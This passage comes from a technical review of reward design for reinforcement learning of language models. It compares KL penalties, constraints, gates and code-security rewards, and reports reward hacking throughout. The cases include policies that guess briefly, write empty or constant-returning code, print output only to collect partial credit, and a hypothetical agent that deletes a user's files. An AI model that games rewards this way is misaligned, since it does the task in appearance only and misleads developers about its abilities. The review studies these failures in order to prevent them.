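| KL penalty only | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With only the weak KL penalty, the policy began exploiting the loophole within about 50 steps. Gradient regularisation delayed this but did not stop it, a weaker result than Ackermann and colleagues report. Projection kept the true reward above 0.5 and reached a slightly higher peak, so it did more than slow learning.

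The two-epoch figures make the higher ranks look better than they would after longer training. Two epochs come to about 190 steps at the reported batch size, and Deng and colleagues say that ranks 5 and 10 stayed free of hacking until step 200. Only rank 1 lasted the full 400 steps. They describe the study as preliminary, and it covers one model, one loophole and one reward. If the reward were a sum of several terms, the clean examples would have to show everything the developer wants. For example, directions learned from long, correct solutions might exclude the changes that make a solution shorter, and the policy would then fail to learn from the brevity reward instead of exploiting it.

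### Several models of the same reward

A reward-model ensemble acts on the reward itself. A developer trains several models to predict the same preferences and uses their average or lowest score as the reward. If each of three models has a 10% chance of overrating a given bad response, and their errors are independent, all three overrate it 0.1% of the time. If they share the error because they learned from the same data, that rate is still 10%. Li and colleagues summarize earlier experiments as showing that ensembles reduce hacking but do not eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors.

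An ensemble also doesn't address the fault in the brevity runs. It improves the estimate of one reward term, but the length check in those runs was already exact, so an ensemble of copies would give a bare guess the same point. This section has results for a sum of separate reward terms only for the KL penalty and gradient regularisation.

### What a strong anchor costs

The formula for π\* does not account for whether a rare behaviour is good. If the reference model finds an elegant solution once in a million attempts, and the solution scores one point more than an ordinary response, a β above 0.072 keeps it as rare as it would keep a shortcut with the same probability and score.

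The good solution often earns more than the shortcut, though, and then a weaker anchor can be the better choice. Suppose the reference model makes a short wrong guess 2% of the time and writes a concise correct solution 0.01% of the time. The guess earns one point, the concise solution two, and everything else nothing. With raw rewards, the optimal policy is:

| β | Guess | Concise and correct | Everything else |
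|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.07% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 5% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 99% | under 0.01% |

Guessing is most common at a middling β and almost disappears at 0.1, but training has to find the concise solution first. At the start, 15% of groups of eight responses contain a guess and fewer than one in a thousand contain a concise solution, so a weakly anchored policy may settle on guessing long before it samples concise solutions often enough to learn from them. Strengthening the anchor to prevent this returns the policy to the higher values of β in the table, where it rarely writes a concise solution.

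A different reference model would change both sides of this trade-off. If supervised training on examples first raised the concise solution's share from 0.01% to 1%, the optimal policy at β = 0.3 would write it 84% of the time and guess 6% of the time.

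## Do gates, constraints and priority rules work better than a sum?

In a weighted sum, success on one reward term can make up for failure on another. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit this, while priority rules restrict when one term can make up for another. A *constraint* sets a level that one term must reach while training maximises another. A gate gives the auxiliary reward only to responses that have received the primary one. When one reward clearly matters most, gates have mostly protected it far better than sums or constraints in the experiments so far. They work poorly for some other goals, including safety.

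### A weight that responds to violations

A developer might want the most accurate model for which at most 20% of answers exceed a length limit. With a cost $c$ and a limit $d$, the general problem is to maximise $\mathbb{E}[r_P]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[c] \leq d$. The *Lagrangian* method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the *multiplier*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r_P] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)\big)$$

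Each round updates the policy to increase $L$ and then adjusts the multiplier λ at rate α. The multiplier rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. The developer no longer has to guess a weight, but the multiplier adds up past violations, so it is often near its peak when the policy first meets the limit.

In an invented example, long answers are correct 90% of the time and short ones 40%, so a penalty λ of 0.5 on long answers makes the two equally rewarding. Each update changes the share of long answers by $0.5(0.5 - \lambda)$ and changes λ by the share minus 0.2, using the values from before the update.

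| Update | Long answers | λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.30 | 78% |
| 2 | 85% | 0.85 | 83% |
| 3 | 68% | 1.50 | 74% |
| 4 | 18% | 1.98 | 49% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.95 | 40% |
| 13 | 0% | 0.35 | 40% |
| 17 | 70% | 0.36 | 75% |

The multiplier λ passes 0.5 at update 2, but the share of long answers doesn't fall below 20% until update 4. By then λ is almost four times too large. Long answers disappear, and accuracy stays 10 points below the 50% that the limit allows until λ comes back down. The share then climbs again, and the cycle repeats about every 16 updates. The share averages about 20% over a cycle, which meets the limit. But only two of the 16 policies are within five points of the limit, and the developer usually keeps only the final policy.

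Delays in measuring violations make the overshoot worse. At update 4, the average share over the last three updates is still 57%, so a multiplier based on that average would keep rising even though the policy already meets the limit.

### Constraints on reward models and on harm

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to stop a policy from over-optimising its reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method and adapts it to a learned reward model. A first run maximises the reward model's score without a KL penalty, and a more trusted "gold" model is used to find the score at which real quality stops improving. A second run uses that score as its target. The multipliers that weight the rewards range from −1 to 1, so a reward that has gone past its target can get a negative weight.

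The original version uses a tanh function to keep the multipliers in this range. The 2025 paper found that this kept them high for too long after the policy had met its constraints. For example, when the underlying value falls from 2.5 to 1.5, its tanh falls only from 0.99 to 0.91. The paper instead clips the multiplier at 1, so it starts to fall immediately. In the example above, a cap of 1 would bring λ back below 0.5 at update 9 instead of update 13.

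*Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) used the Lagrangian method to limit harmful answers. It trains a reward model on human preferences for helpfulness and a cost model on separate preferences for harmlessness, then maximises average reward subject to a limit on average cost. The limit requires the cost to have a meaningful zero, but comparisons show only which of two answers is worse. The cost model therefore also learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, as *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes.

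Researchers have since questioned both the stability of this method and what it guarantees. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF, because the policy and the multiplier change together. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also take images, estimates the cost with a moving average and updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

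$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is the estimated cost. For small steps, λ changes by about $\alpha \lambda^2 J_C$. A multiplier that has fallen to 0.1 therefore responds to the same violation 400 times more slowly than one at 2.

Two later methods address the cycling. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims for a guarantee about the last policy instead of the average one. Optimistic updates generally extrapolate from the last two measurements. At update 4 in the example, such an update would replace the share of 17.5% with 2 × 17.5 − 67.5 = −32.5% and lower λ by 0.525 instead of 0.025. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, which removes this source of cycling, but the penalty has to be large enough from the start.

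The guarantee is weak because the limit applies to an average. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. Its own method, HC-RLHF, replaces the average limit with a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two more successors: RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO, which reaches the constrained objective through supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

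### Judges instead of a multiplier

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, a paper from Meta, dropped the multiplier altogether. Their method sorts prompts into tasks and gives each task its own reward model and its own set of *judges*. A judge can be a rule, such as a unit test or a check of the final answer, or a language model that looks for factual errors, unsafe content or needless refusals. The main version scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

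$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if every judge passes } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\bar y$ is a baseline response to the same prompt, and σ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. Any response that passes scores higher than any that fails, however much the reward model likes the failing one.

Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, user engagement, and harmful prompts. They compared this version with PPO on a single reward model:

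| | Before | PPO | With judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming), no examples in the prompt | 51% | 0.2% | 63% |
| MBPP, four examples | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming), no examples | 15% | 0.6% | 76% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 66% | 71% |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 16% | 12% | 4% |

Xu and colleagues call the fall to nearly zero severe reward hacking. The PPO model's scores were normal when the prompt included four examples, so it could still program. It had probably learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly but the tests could not run. When Xu and colleagues removed the judges from their own method, its scores without examples also dropped after about 180 steps.

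Both comparisons show that checking correctness helps, but neither isolates the effect of the gate. The PPO run had no access to the unit tests, and no run added the judges' verdicts to the reward as ordinary terms. The judges also didn't enforce safety strictly enough to prevent a tradeoff between safety and willingness to answer. The share of unsafe answers rose by two percentage points while needless refusals fell.

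### Brevity pays only when the answer is correct

In their *GDPO* experiments, Liu and colleagues gated only the length reward. A response earned it only if it was correct and stayed within 4,000 tokens. Their general version gives the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a chosen threshold, so it also works with graded scores.

The gate can make a long answer worth writing. With separate rewards of equal weight, going over the length limit could never raise the expected reward. With the gate, a short correct answer earns 2 and a long correct one earns 1, so a longer attempt raises the expected reward if it more than doubles the chance of success, for example from 10% to 30%.

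The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME fit this calculation:

| Training | Length reward | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Separate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Separate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the gate raised accuracy by 4.6 points, to slightly above the original model's, but many more answers exceeded the limit. A developer who needs short answers even if accuracy is lower would prefer the separate reward. The accuracy gain is also uncertain, because the test has only 30 problems and the gain is fewer than two more problems solved. Averaged over all five mathematics benchmarks, the gate added 1.4 points with GDPO and nothing with GRPO. Liu and colleagues say that GRPO failed to use the looser limit to improve accuracy, but they don't explain why.

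The gate also made the length weight more useful. With the gate, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers under both algorithms. At a weight of 0.25, a longer answer earns a higher expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than a quarter of its current value, which is true for many more problems than at a weight of 1.

### Trust-Anchored Gating

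Li and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG. It first chooses one reward as the *anchor* and then makes the others conditional on it:

$$f_{\text{TAG}} = R_{\text{anchor}}\;\frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The sums run over the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda_k$ is now a fixed bonus weight instead of a multiplier. With correctness as the anchor and a single auxiliary reward with λ = 1, TAG compares with other rules as follows:

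| Rule | Neither | Auxiliary only | Correct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −4.25 | −2.25 | −2.25 | −0.25 |
| Correctness plus gated auxiliary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| TAG | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last two rows differ only by a factor of two, which GRPO's normalisation removes. So for two binary rewards of equal weight, TAG under GRPO is the same method as GRPO with Liu and colleagues' gate. TAG adds a convergence theorem and a procedure for choosing the anchor.

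The gate avoids the problem that made small weights unsafe. In the earlier example with three brief wrong answers and no correct one, all eight responses score zero under TAG, so the policy doesn't change. If one of the other five is correct but long, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the brief wrong answers get −0.38.

Theorem 2 uses the same three-behaviour model in which Theorem 1 shows that a plain sum fails. If correctness is the anchor, the compatibility η is below one and the primary success rate ρ is above zero, then GRPO's average update leads to the primary-favouring behaviour from any starting point, for any positive λ. As in Theorem 1, the proof compares the scores of the primary-favouring and auxiliary-favouring behaviours. When they don't both earn every reward, the auxiliary-favouring behaviour now scores zero and the primary-favouring one scores $1/(1+\lambda)$ with probability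 ρ, so the primary-favouring behaviour never scores lower and sometimes scores higher.

TAG settled on the right behaviour in 395 iterations in the case where the plain sum took 10,235 to reach the wrong one. TAG can be much slower when the two behaviours earn nearly the same reward. With η = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, it needed 1.2 million iterations from one starting point.

Like Theorem 1, this result does not cover concise reasoning, where a gate can still reduce accuracy. Wrong answers earn nothing under a gate, but a concise style that succeeds with probability $p_c$ still earns more than a thorough one with probability $p_t$ whenever $(1+\lambda)\,p_c > p_t$. With λ = 1, a style that is always brief and right 60% of the time earns 0.6, while one that is always long and right 95% of the time earns 0.475.

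### Results beside the minimum and Lagrangian rules

The table shows results from Li and colleagues' brevity experiments. "Both" is the share of single attempts that are correct and short.

| Training | 1.7B: pass@4 | Tokens | Both | 4B: pass@4 | Tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 328 | 4.3% | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 9 | 12.5% | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
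| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 9 | 12.7% | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| TAG | 0.453 | 220 | 16.4% | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

On the 4B model, TAG made answers 44% shorter than correctness-only training did and kept most of the accuracy. Accuracy fell more on single attempts, from 50.3% to 43.8%. The policy also gave short wrong answers 37% of the time, although these received no reward. It had probably learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then did the same on others.

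TAG's results were closer to correctness-only training when the auxiliary reward was deliberately flawed. With the reward for negative answers, pass@4 was 0.494 for the 1.7B model and 0.632 for the 4B model, compared with 0.481 and 0.634 for correctness-only training. In the programming runs, the reward for fast programs lowered the average running time of the 4B model's programs from 486 to 434 milliseconds without lowering pass@4, and raised the share of programs that were correct and faster than the human solution from 16.4% to 21.5%. With the brevity reward, the 30B model's accuracy was 0.663, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone and 0.579 for the average.

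The advantage was much smaller for the Llama models with the brevity reward. TAG's accuracy was 0.657 for the 3B model and 0.627 for the 8B model, and the Lagrangian rule also kept both above 0.6. Training on correctness alone reached 0.766 for both models. These models could already solve about half of the problems, so other rules could also lead them to reason briefly. With the reward for negative answers, accuracy under the Lagrangian rule fell to 0.081 and 0.066, while TAG matched or slightly exceeded correctness-only training.

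### Why the multiplier reached zero too late

Li and colleagues' Lagrangian rule sets the reward to correctness plus ν times the auxiliary reward. The multiplier ν starts at 0.5 and falls once at least half of the responses earn the auxiliary reward. It reached zero within about 20 steps of starting to fall, and the policy trained on correctness alone for the rest of the run. The policy still ended with 9-token answers. By the time ν reached zero, it hardly ever sampled any reasoning, so the correctness reward had almost no reasoning to reinforce.

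GRPO probably contributed to this, because the multiplier ν cancels like any other weight in a group without a correct answer. Short answers in those groups were reinforced just as strongly when ν was 0.01 as when it was 0.5, so it mattered only whether ν was above zero.

These runs are a limited test of constraints because they set the floor on the auxiliary reward. Meeting that floor for the negative-answer reward required wrong answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a policy that gives negative answers to half of all problems must get at least 45% of all problems wrong. A developer who cares most about correctness could set the floor on correctness instead, but Li and colleagues did not test this. It might not have helped the Qwen models either, since a larger weight on correctness has no effect in a group where every answer is wrong.

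### Why the minimum rule fails without paying for brevity alone

The minimum of the two rewards is 1 only if a response earns both, so a short wrong answer gets nothing, but neither does a long correct one. When training began, 0.3% of the 4B model's responses were both correct and short, and the minimum rule did not reward the model for first learning to solve problems with longer responses.

The "Both" column above is the average reward under the minimum rule. Guessing in 9 tokens scored 0.205, more than the 0.118 scored by the model trained on correctness alone. The TAG policy would have scored 0.332, so the minimum rule ranks it highest, but training on the minimum did not produce that policy. TAG gives half the reward for a long correct answer, which lets the policy move from long correct answers to short ones.

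When one of the rewards is for negative answers, the minimum rule gives reward only on the 5% of problems whose true answer is negative. On the other problems, a correct answer earns no more reward than a wrong one, so habitually answering with negative numbers doesn't lower the reward. The 4B model ended with 76% negative answers and a pass@4 of 0.051. The 1.7B model didn't develop this habit and reached a pass@4 of 0.387.

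A softer rule adds the logarithms of sigmoids:

$$\sum_k \log \sigma\big(4(r_k - 0.5)\big)$$

With graded rewards, it favours balanced scores, because raising a term from 0 to 0.5 adds 1.43 and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.57. A response that scores (0.4, 0.4) therefore beats one that scores (1, 0). No weighted sum could rank the (0.4, 0.4) response first among the three in the first section's Pareto example.

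With 0-or-1 rewards, each success adds 2, so the rule is a rescaled plain sum and GRPO computes the same advantages from either. Li and colleagues' brevity runs confirmed this, with single-attempt accuracies of 12.5% and 20.0% for the rule and 11.9% and 20.7% for the average. Even with graded rewards, the rule treats its terms alike, so it cannot put correctness first.

### Choosing the anchor from trial runs

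A developer who knows that correctness matters most can simply name it as the anchor. TAG's selection procedure is for cases where nobody has decided, and it works as follows:

1. Train a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps.
2. Sample responses from each trained copy to 256 held-out prompts.
3. Measure the copy's KL divergence from the original model, divided by the number of tokens it wrote.
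4. Choose the reward with the smallest value, discard the copies, and start the main training from the original model.

The idea is that an exploitable reward pulls the policy towards behaviour that the original model almost never produced. The *forward* KL divergence is measured on the original model's responses, which rarely contain the new behaviour, so it barely rises when that behaviour appears. If 5% of the trained policy's output is new, the forward KL is at most about 0.05, however rare that output was under the original model. The *reverse* KL is measured on the trained policy's own responses, so it is larger the rarer the new behaviour was under the original model.

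The reverse KL selected correctness in every setting tested. In mathematics, the values per token were:

| Model and auxiliary reward | Auxiliary reward alone | Correctness alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 3.47 | 0.29 |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 4.25 | 0.18 |
| 4B, brevity | 4.18 | 1.01 |
| 4B, negative answers | 1.46 | 0.52 |

The forward KL would have chosen brevity for the 4B model, at 0.15 compared with 0.68 for correctness.

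The margins are less reliable than they look, because one of the 4B model's two correctness runs drifted almost twice as far as the other, probably only by chance. The negative-answer run drifted only 1.4 times as far as the higher of the two.

Dividing the divergence by length may also be why the procedure did not choose brevity. If the 1.7B brevity copy wrote about 9 tokens and the correctness copy about 330, as in the main runs, their total divergences were roughly 31 and 96 nats, and the procedure would have chosen brevity without the division. Li and colleagues' theoretical argument for the reverse KL concerns the total divergence, so it does not justify dividing by length.

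More generally, the procedure picks whatever the original model already does most naturally, so it can choose an auxiliary reward if the model earns that reward often but seldom solves the task.

### Goals that a gate ranks wrongly

Some tasks have no single primary goal. A medical assistant should be both helpful and harmless, and a research summary should be both accurate and well cited. If accuracy is the anchor, an accurate summary with no citations still earns half the reward, while an inaccurate summary earns nothing for its citations. Making citations the anchor reverses this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TAG does not handle tasks with several primary goals.

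A gate also depends heavily on the accuracy of its anchor. If a short wrong answer passes the correctness check, it earns the full reward of 1 and unlocks every other bonus, while a correct long solution earns 0.5. Li and colleagues note that a small drift in the trial runs doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the developer wants.

When the primary reward is very rare, a gate leaves the policy little to learn from. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 99% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and cause no update. Making no update is still better than training the policy to guess. The Qwen models learned well under TAG from starting accuracies of 5% and 7%, but Llama-3.2-3B, which started at about 6% on the same hard problems, reached only 0.179 with TAG, compared with 0.201 for correctness alone and 0.172 for the collapsed average. A graded primary reward, such as the share of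 tests passed, would let more groups contribute updates.

Safety requirements should hold whether or not the task succeeds. Suppose an agent's anchor is task completion and its auxiliary reward is for leaving the user's files intact. An agent that fails the task and deletes the files scores zero, the same as one that fails but leaves them intact. An agent that completes the task and deletes the files scores 0.5, so the update reinforces this behavior over failing with the files intact.

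Making safety the first condition fixes that ranking, but the best choice still depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose unsafe behaviour earns 0, a safe failure earns 1 and a safe success earns 2. On a difficult task, an attempt might succeed safely 30% of the time, fail safely 30% of the time and cause damage 40% of the time. The attempt earns 0.9 on average, so it is better to do nothing, which counts as a safe failure and earns 1. If a safe success earns 4 instead, the attempt averages 1.5, and training favours it despite the 40% chance of damage. A strict limit on how often damage occurs would rule out the attempt however large the reward for success.

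## What happens when code is rewarded for correctness, quality, robustness and security together?

A program that passes its tests can still be unsafe to run. In BaxBench, a benchmark that attacks generated back-end applications, exploits worked on about half of the functionally correct ones, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*, a systematic review of 628 studies (Kadam, 2026). Developers therefore add rewards for security, code quality or robustness to the reward for passing tests. So far, these combined rewards have worked better than the combinations of correctness and brevity rewards in earlier sections. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tool that gave the reward has often also graded the result.

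### How developers score each property

Developers mostly check correctness with unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. They can check quality and security with static analysers. A type checker reports mismatched types and missing type annotations (notes on what kind of value a function takes and returns). A security scanner can trace how data flows through a program. If text from a user reaches a database command unchecked, the scanner warns of SQL injection, an attack in which the user's text becomes part of the command.

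*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) points out that static analysers mostly match surface patterns, so they miss vulnerabilities that depend on other packages or on run-time behaviour. A learned vulnerability detector is a language model trained on labelled examples of vulnerable and repaired code, and it can also judge fragments that don't compile. For robustness, developers can check that a program never crashes, or have a second model write tests designed to break it.

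Each of these scores has a shortcut:

| Property | Typical score | A way to earn it without a better program |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of unit tests passed | Memorise the answers to the known tests |
| Quality | No complaints from a type checker | Write almost nothing |
| Security | No warnings from a scanner or detector | Write almost nothing |
| Robustness | No crashes | Catch every error and return a default value |

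Conflicts also arise when the policy isn't exploiting the rewards. Checking that a file path stays inside an allowed folder makes a program safer, but it adds lines and a little running time. A program that recovers from every malformed input is harder to read than one that assumes clean data. A speed reward or a tight length limit can therefore make code less secure. Other improvements involve almost no trade-off. For example, a parameterised query, which passes the user's text to the database separately from the command, is about as long as the unsafe version.

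### Quality alone, and quality with tests

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, first tried rewarding code quality alone. The model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. Their method, REAL, adds a reward for unit tests:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

The quality reward is 1 if the analyser finds no fault and 0 otherwise, and the function reward is the share of tests passed. A program that doesn't run gets −1 instead. The paper describes the combined reward as an average, which corresponds to α = 0.5.

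The penalty makes an empty program a bad choice if the tests call a function that the program never defines. But a function that just returns a constant runs and contains nothing for a security scanner to flag. It earns at least 0.5, as much as a correct program with one vulnerability. The same tie preceded the collapses in the brevity runs.

REAL did not collapse. Yao and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on three datasets. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 types of security weakness, SafeSQL consists of database tasks open to SQL injection, and APPS+ has algorithmic problems with a type checker as the quality score. The table gives results for two of the nine combinations of model and dataset:

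| Task and model | Reward | Passes all tests | No faults found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL, 7B | None (original model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| | Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| | Quality only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| | Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |
| APPS+, 0.5B | None (original model) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
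| | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |

On SafeSQL, rewarding the models only for passing tests did the most harm, because nothing in that reward discouraged insecure code. It taught the 7B model to write queries that return the right rows but that the scanner almost always flags as open to injection. The share of clean programs also fell below 10% for the two smaller models.

Training on the quality reward alone hurt the smallest model most. The 0.5B model almost stopped solving APPS+ problems, while the 7B model's pass rate fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%.

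Adding the quality reward to the tests reduced correctness only slightly in most cases. On SafeSQL, the combined run solved one fewer of the 85 problems than the tests-only run at every model size. The largest loss was on SecCodePLT+, where the 0.5B model passed 58.5% with both rewards and 73.2% with tests alone.

The plain sum probably worked because a policy can earn the quality reward while still trying to solve the problem. Unlike a 200-token limit, type annotations and parameterised queries don't rule out any correct solution. In an example from SafeSQL, the 0.5B model first learned to write safe queries with incorrect logic, then corrected the logic later in training. The model again learned to earn the easier reward first, but it kept attempting the task, so there were still attempts for the test reward to reinforce.

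### Rewarding security without running tests

A developer can't always run tests. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, had a language model write 24,000 programming tasks likely to induce vulnerabilities, and considered test suites for all of them too expensive. Their method, SecCoderX, compares each new program $y$ with the one that the original model wrote for the same prompt. It uses four scores:

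- $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if a learned detector finds the program secure and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, counted in lines. It is −0.5 for a cut of between 30% and 50%, and −2 for anything more extreme in either direction.
- $r_{\text{ast}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the two programs' syntax trees match, ignoring the names of variables.
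- $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for the required output format.

The total includes an *interaction term*, which multiplies the scores for security, length and similarity:

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

For some invented programs in the correct format, the formula gives:

| Program | $r_{\text{vul}}$ | $r_{\text{len}}$ | $r_{\text{ast}}$ | Total |
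|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, small change to the original | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Secure, restructured | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Insecure, similar length | 0 | 1 | any | 2 |
| Secure, 40% shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Secure, almost empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Secure, 60% longer | 2 | −2 | 0.6 | −5.4 |

An almost empty program now scores far below an insecure one of normal length. The interaction term gives security its full value only when the program keeps roughly its original length.

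The similarity score anchors the policy to the structure of one program, whereas a KL penalty would anchor it to a model's probabilities. Anchoring to a program favours small repairs to the original and discourages some useful changes. If a ten-line function needs six more lines to validate its input, the secure version is 60% longer and scores worse than an insecure one. It even scores worse than an almost empty program, because similarity multiplies the negative length score, so higher similarity makes the penalty larger. A cleaner design with a different structure also earns less than a patch.

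None of the four scores depends on whether the program works. If the original program is wrong, a secure program that keeps the mistake can earn a higher reward than one that corrects it. This could happen often, since the original 7B model's average functionality score was only 57% on the security benchmarks. The detector checks only for the weakness that each prompt targets, so a program written to avoid SQL injection can leave files exposed without losing reward.

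### What SecCoderX gained

Wu and colleagues tested SecCoderX on two security benchmarks, CyberSecEval and CWEval, with checkers other than their own detector. CWEval runs tests for functionality, while Gemini-2.5-Flash judged functionality on CyberSecEval. The joint score averages functionality over all programs and counts every insecure program as zero:

| Model | Secure: before, after | Functionality: before, after | Joint score: before, after |
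|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 44.0%, 49.0% | 39.4%, 41.8% | 20.0%, 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.6%, 55.4% | 52.4%, 51.0% | 28.4%, 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6%, 54.0% | 57.3%, 56.3% | 32.5%, 35.8% |

The joint score rose by 2 to 3.5 points, which the paper's abstract reports as a relative gain of "approximately 10%". Two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, lowered the 7B Qwen model's joint score to about 20%, mainly because the resulting programs worked less often. On CWEval alone, SecCoderX raised the Qwen model's joint score by 1.4 points and lowered CodeLlama's by 0.9. The gain is modest, but it was measured with checkers not used in training.

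Wu and colleagues also retrained the 7B Qwen model without each reward in turn:

| Training | Secure | Functionality | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| All rewards | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |
| Without vulnerability reward | 48.1% | 59.7% | 33.2% |
| Without length reward | 48.3% | 57.1% | 33.5% |
| Without similarity reward | 56.0% | 50.8% | 36.4% |
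| Without format reward | 55.4% | 54.6% | 36.4% |

The similarity reward preserved functionality. Without it, functionality was 5.6 points lower, but more of the programs were secure and the joint score was slightly higher. These figures do not show that the similarity reward was worth including for a developer who wants programs that are both secure and working.

Functionality rose slightly when Wu and colleagues removed the length reward, so the reward was not acting as a proxy for functionality. They suggest that the reward helped security by keeping the search close to the original program.

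Differences of half a point in the joint score are too small to interpret. Without the vulnerability reward, the interaction term also disappears, so the policy trains only on length and format. Functionality still ended 2.4 points above the original model's, although that reward doesn't measure whether a program works.

### A security score that never changes

A reward term can also be useless because every response earns full marks on it. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives functionality 60% of the weight and security 40%, and takes the security score from Bandit, a security scanner for Python. In a pilot evaluation with 20 prompts for each of four trained models, Bandit flagged nothing, so every output got the maximum security score. Yet between 40% and 85% of each model's outputs were not valid Python, and only one of the 80 outputs passed any test.

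If the training samples were as clean as the evaluation outputs, the security reward was constant and gave the policy no learning signal. It still made up nearly all of the reported average reward, which was 0.40 for three models and 0.41 for the fourth.

A benchmark of three other models, which Sijwali and Saha ran before training, shows why a clean scan can mislead:

| | DeepSeek-6.7B | CodeLlama-7B | StarCoder2-7B |
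|---|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | 83.4% | 48.9% | 20.2% |
| Passes all tests | 14.3% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| No security findings | 96.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The weakest programmer has the best security record. A model that writes little working code also writes little code that a scanner would flag.

The functional reward adds a further risk because it gives partial credit, so that the policy can learn even when no program passes. It awards 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. A program that only prints a zero therefore earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, while a correct program with the lowest possible security score earns 0.6. The pilot is too small to show whether the policy would exploit this in a longer run.

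### Tests that adapt to the program

Better tests can remove some of these shortcuts. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train one model to write programs and another to break them. In each round:

1. The code model writes several programs for a problem.
2. The test model reads each program and writes sets of five tests aimed at its weaknesses.
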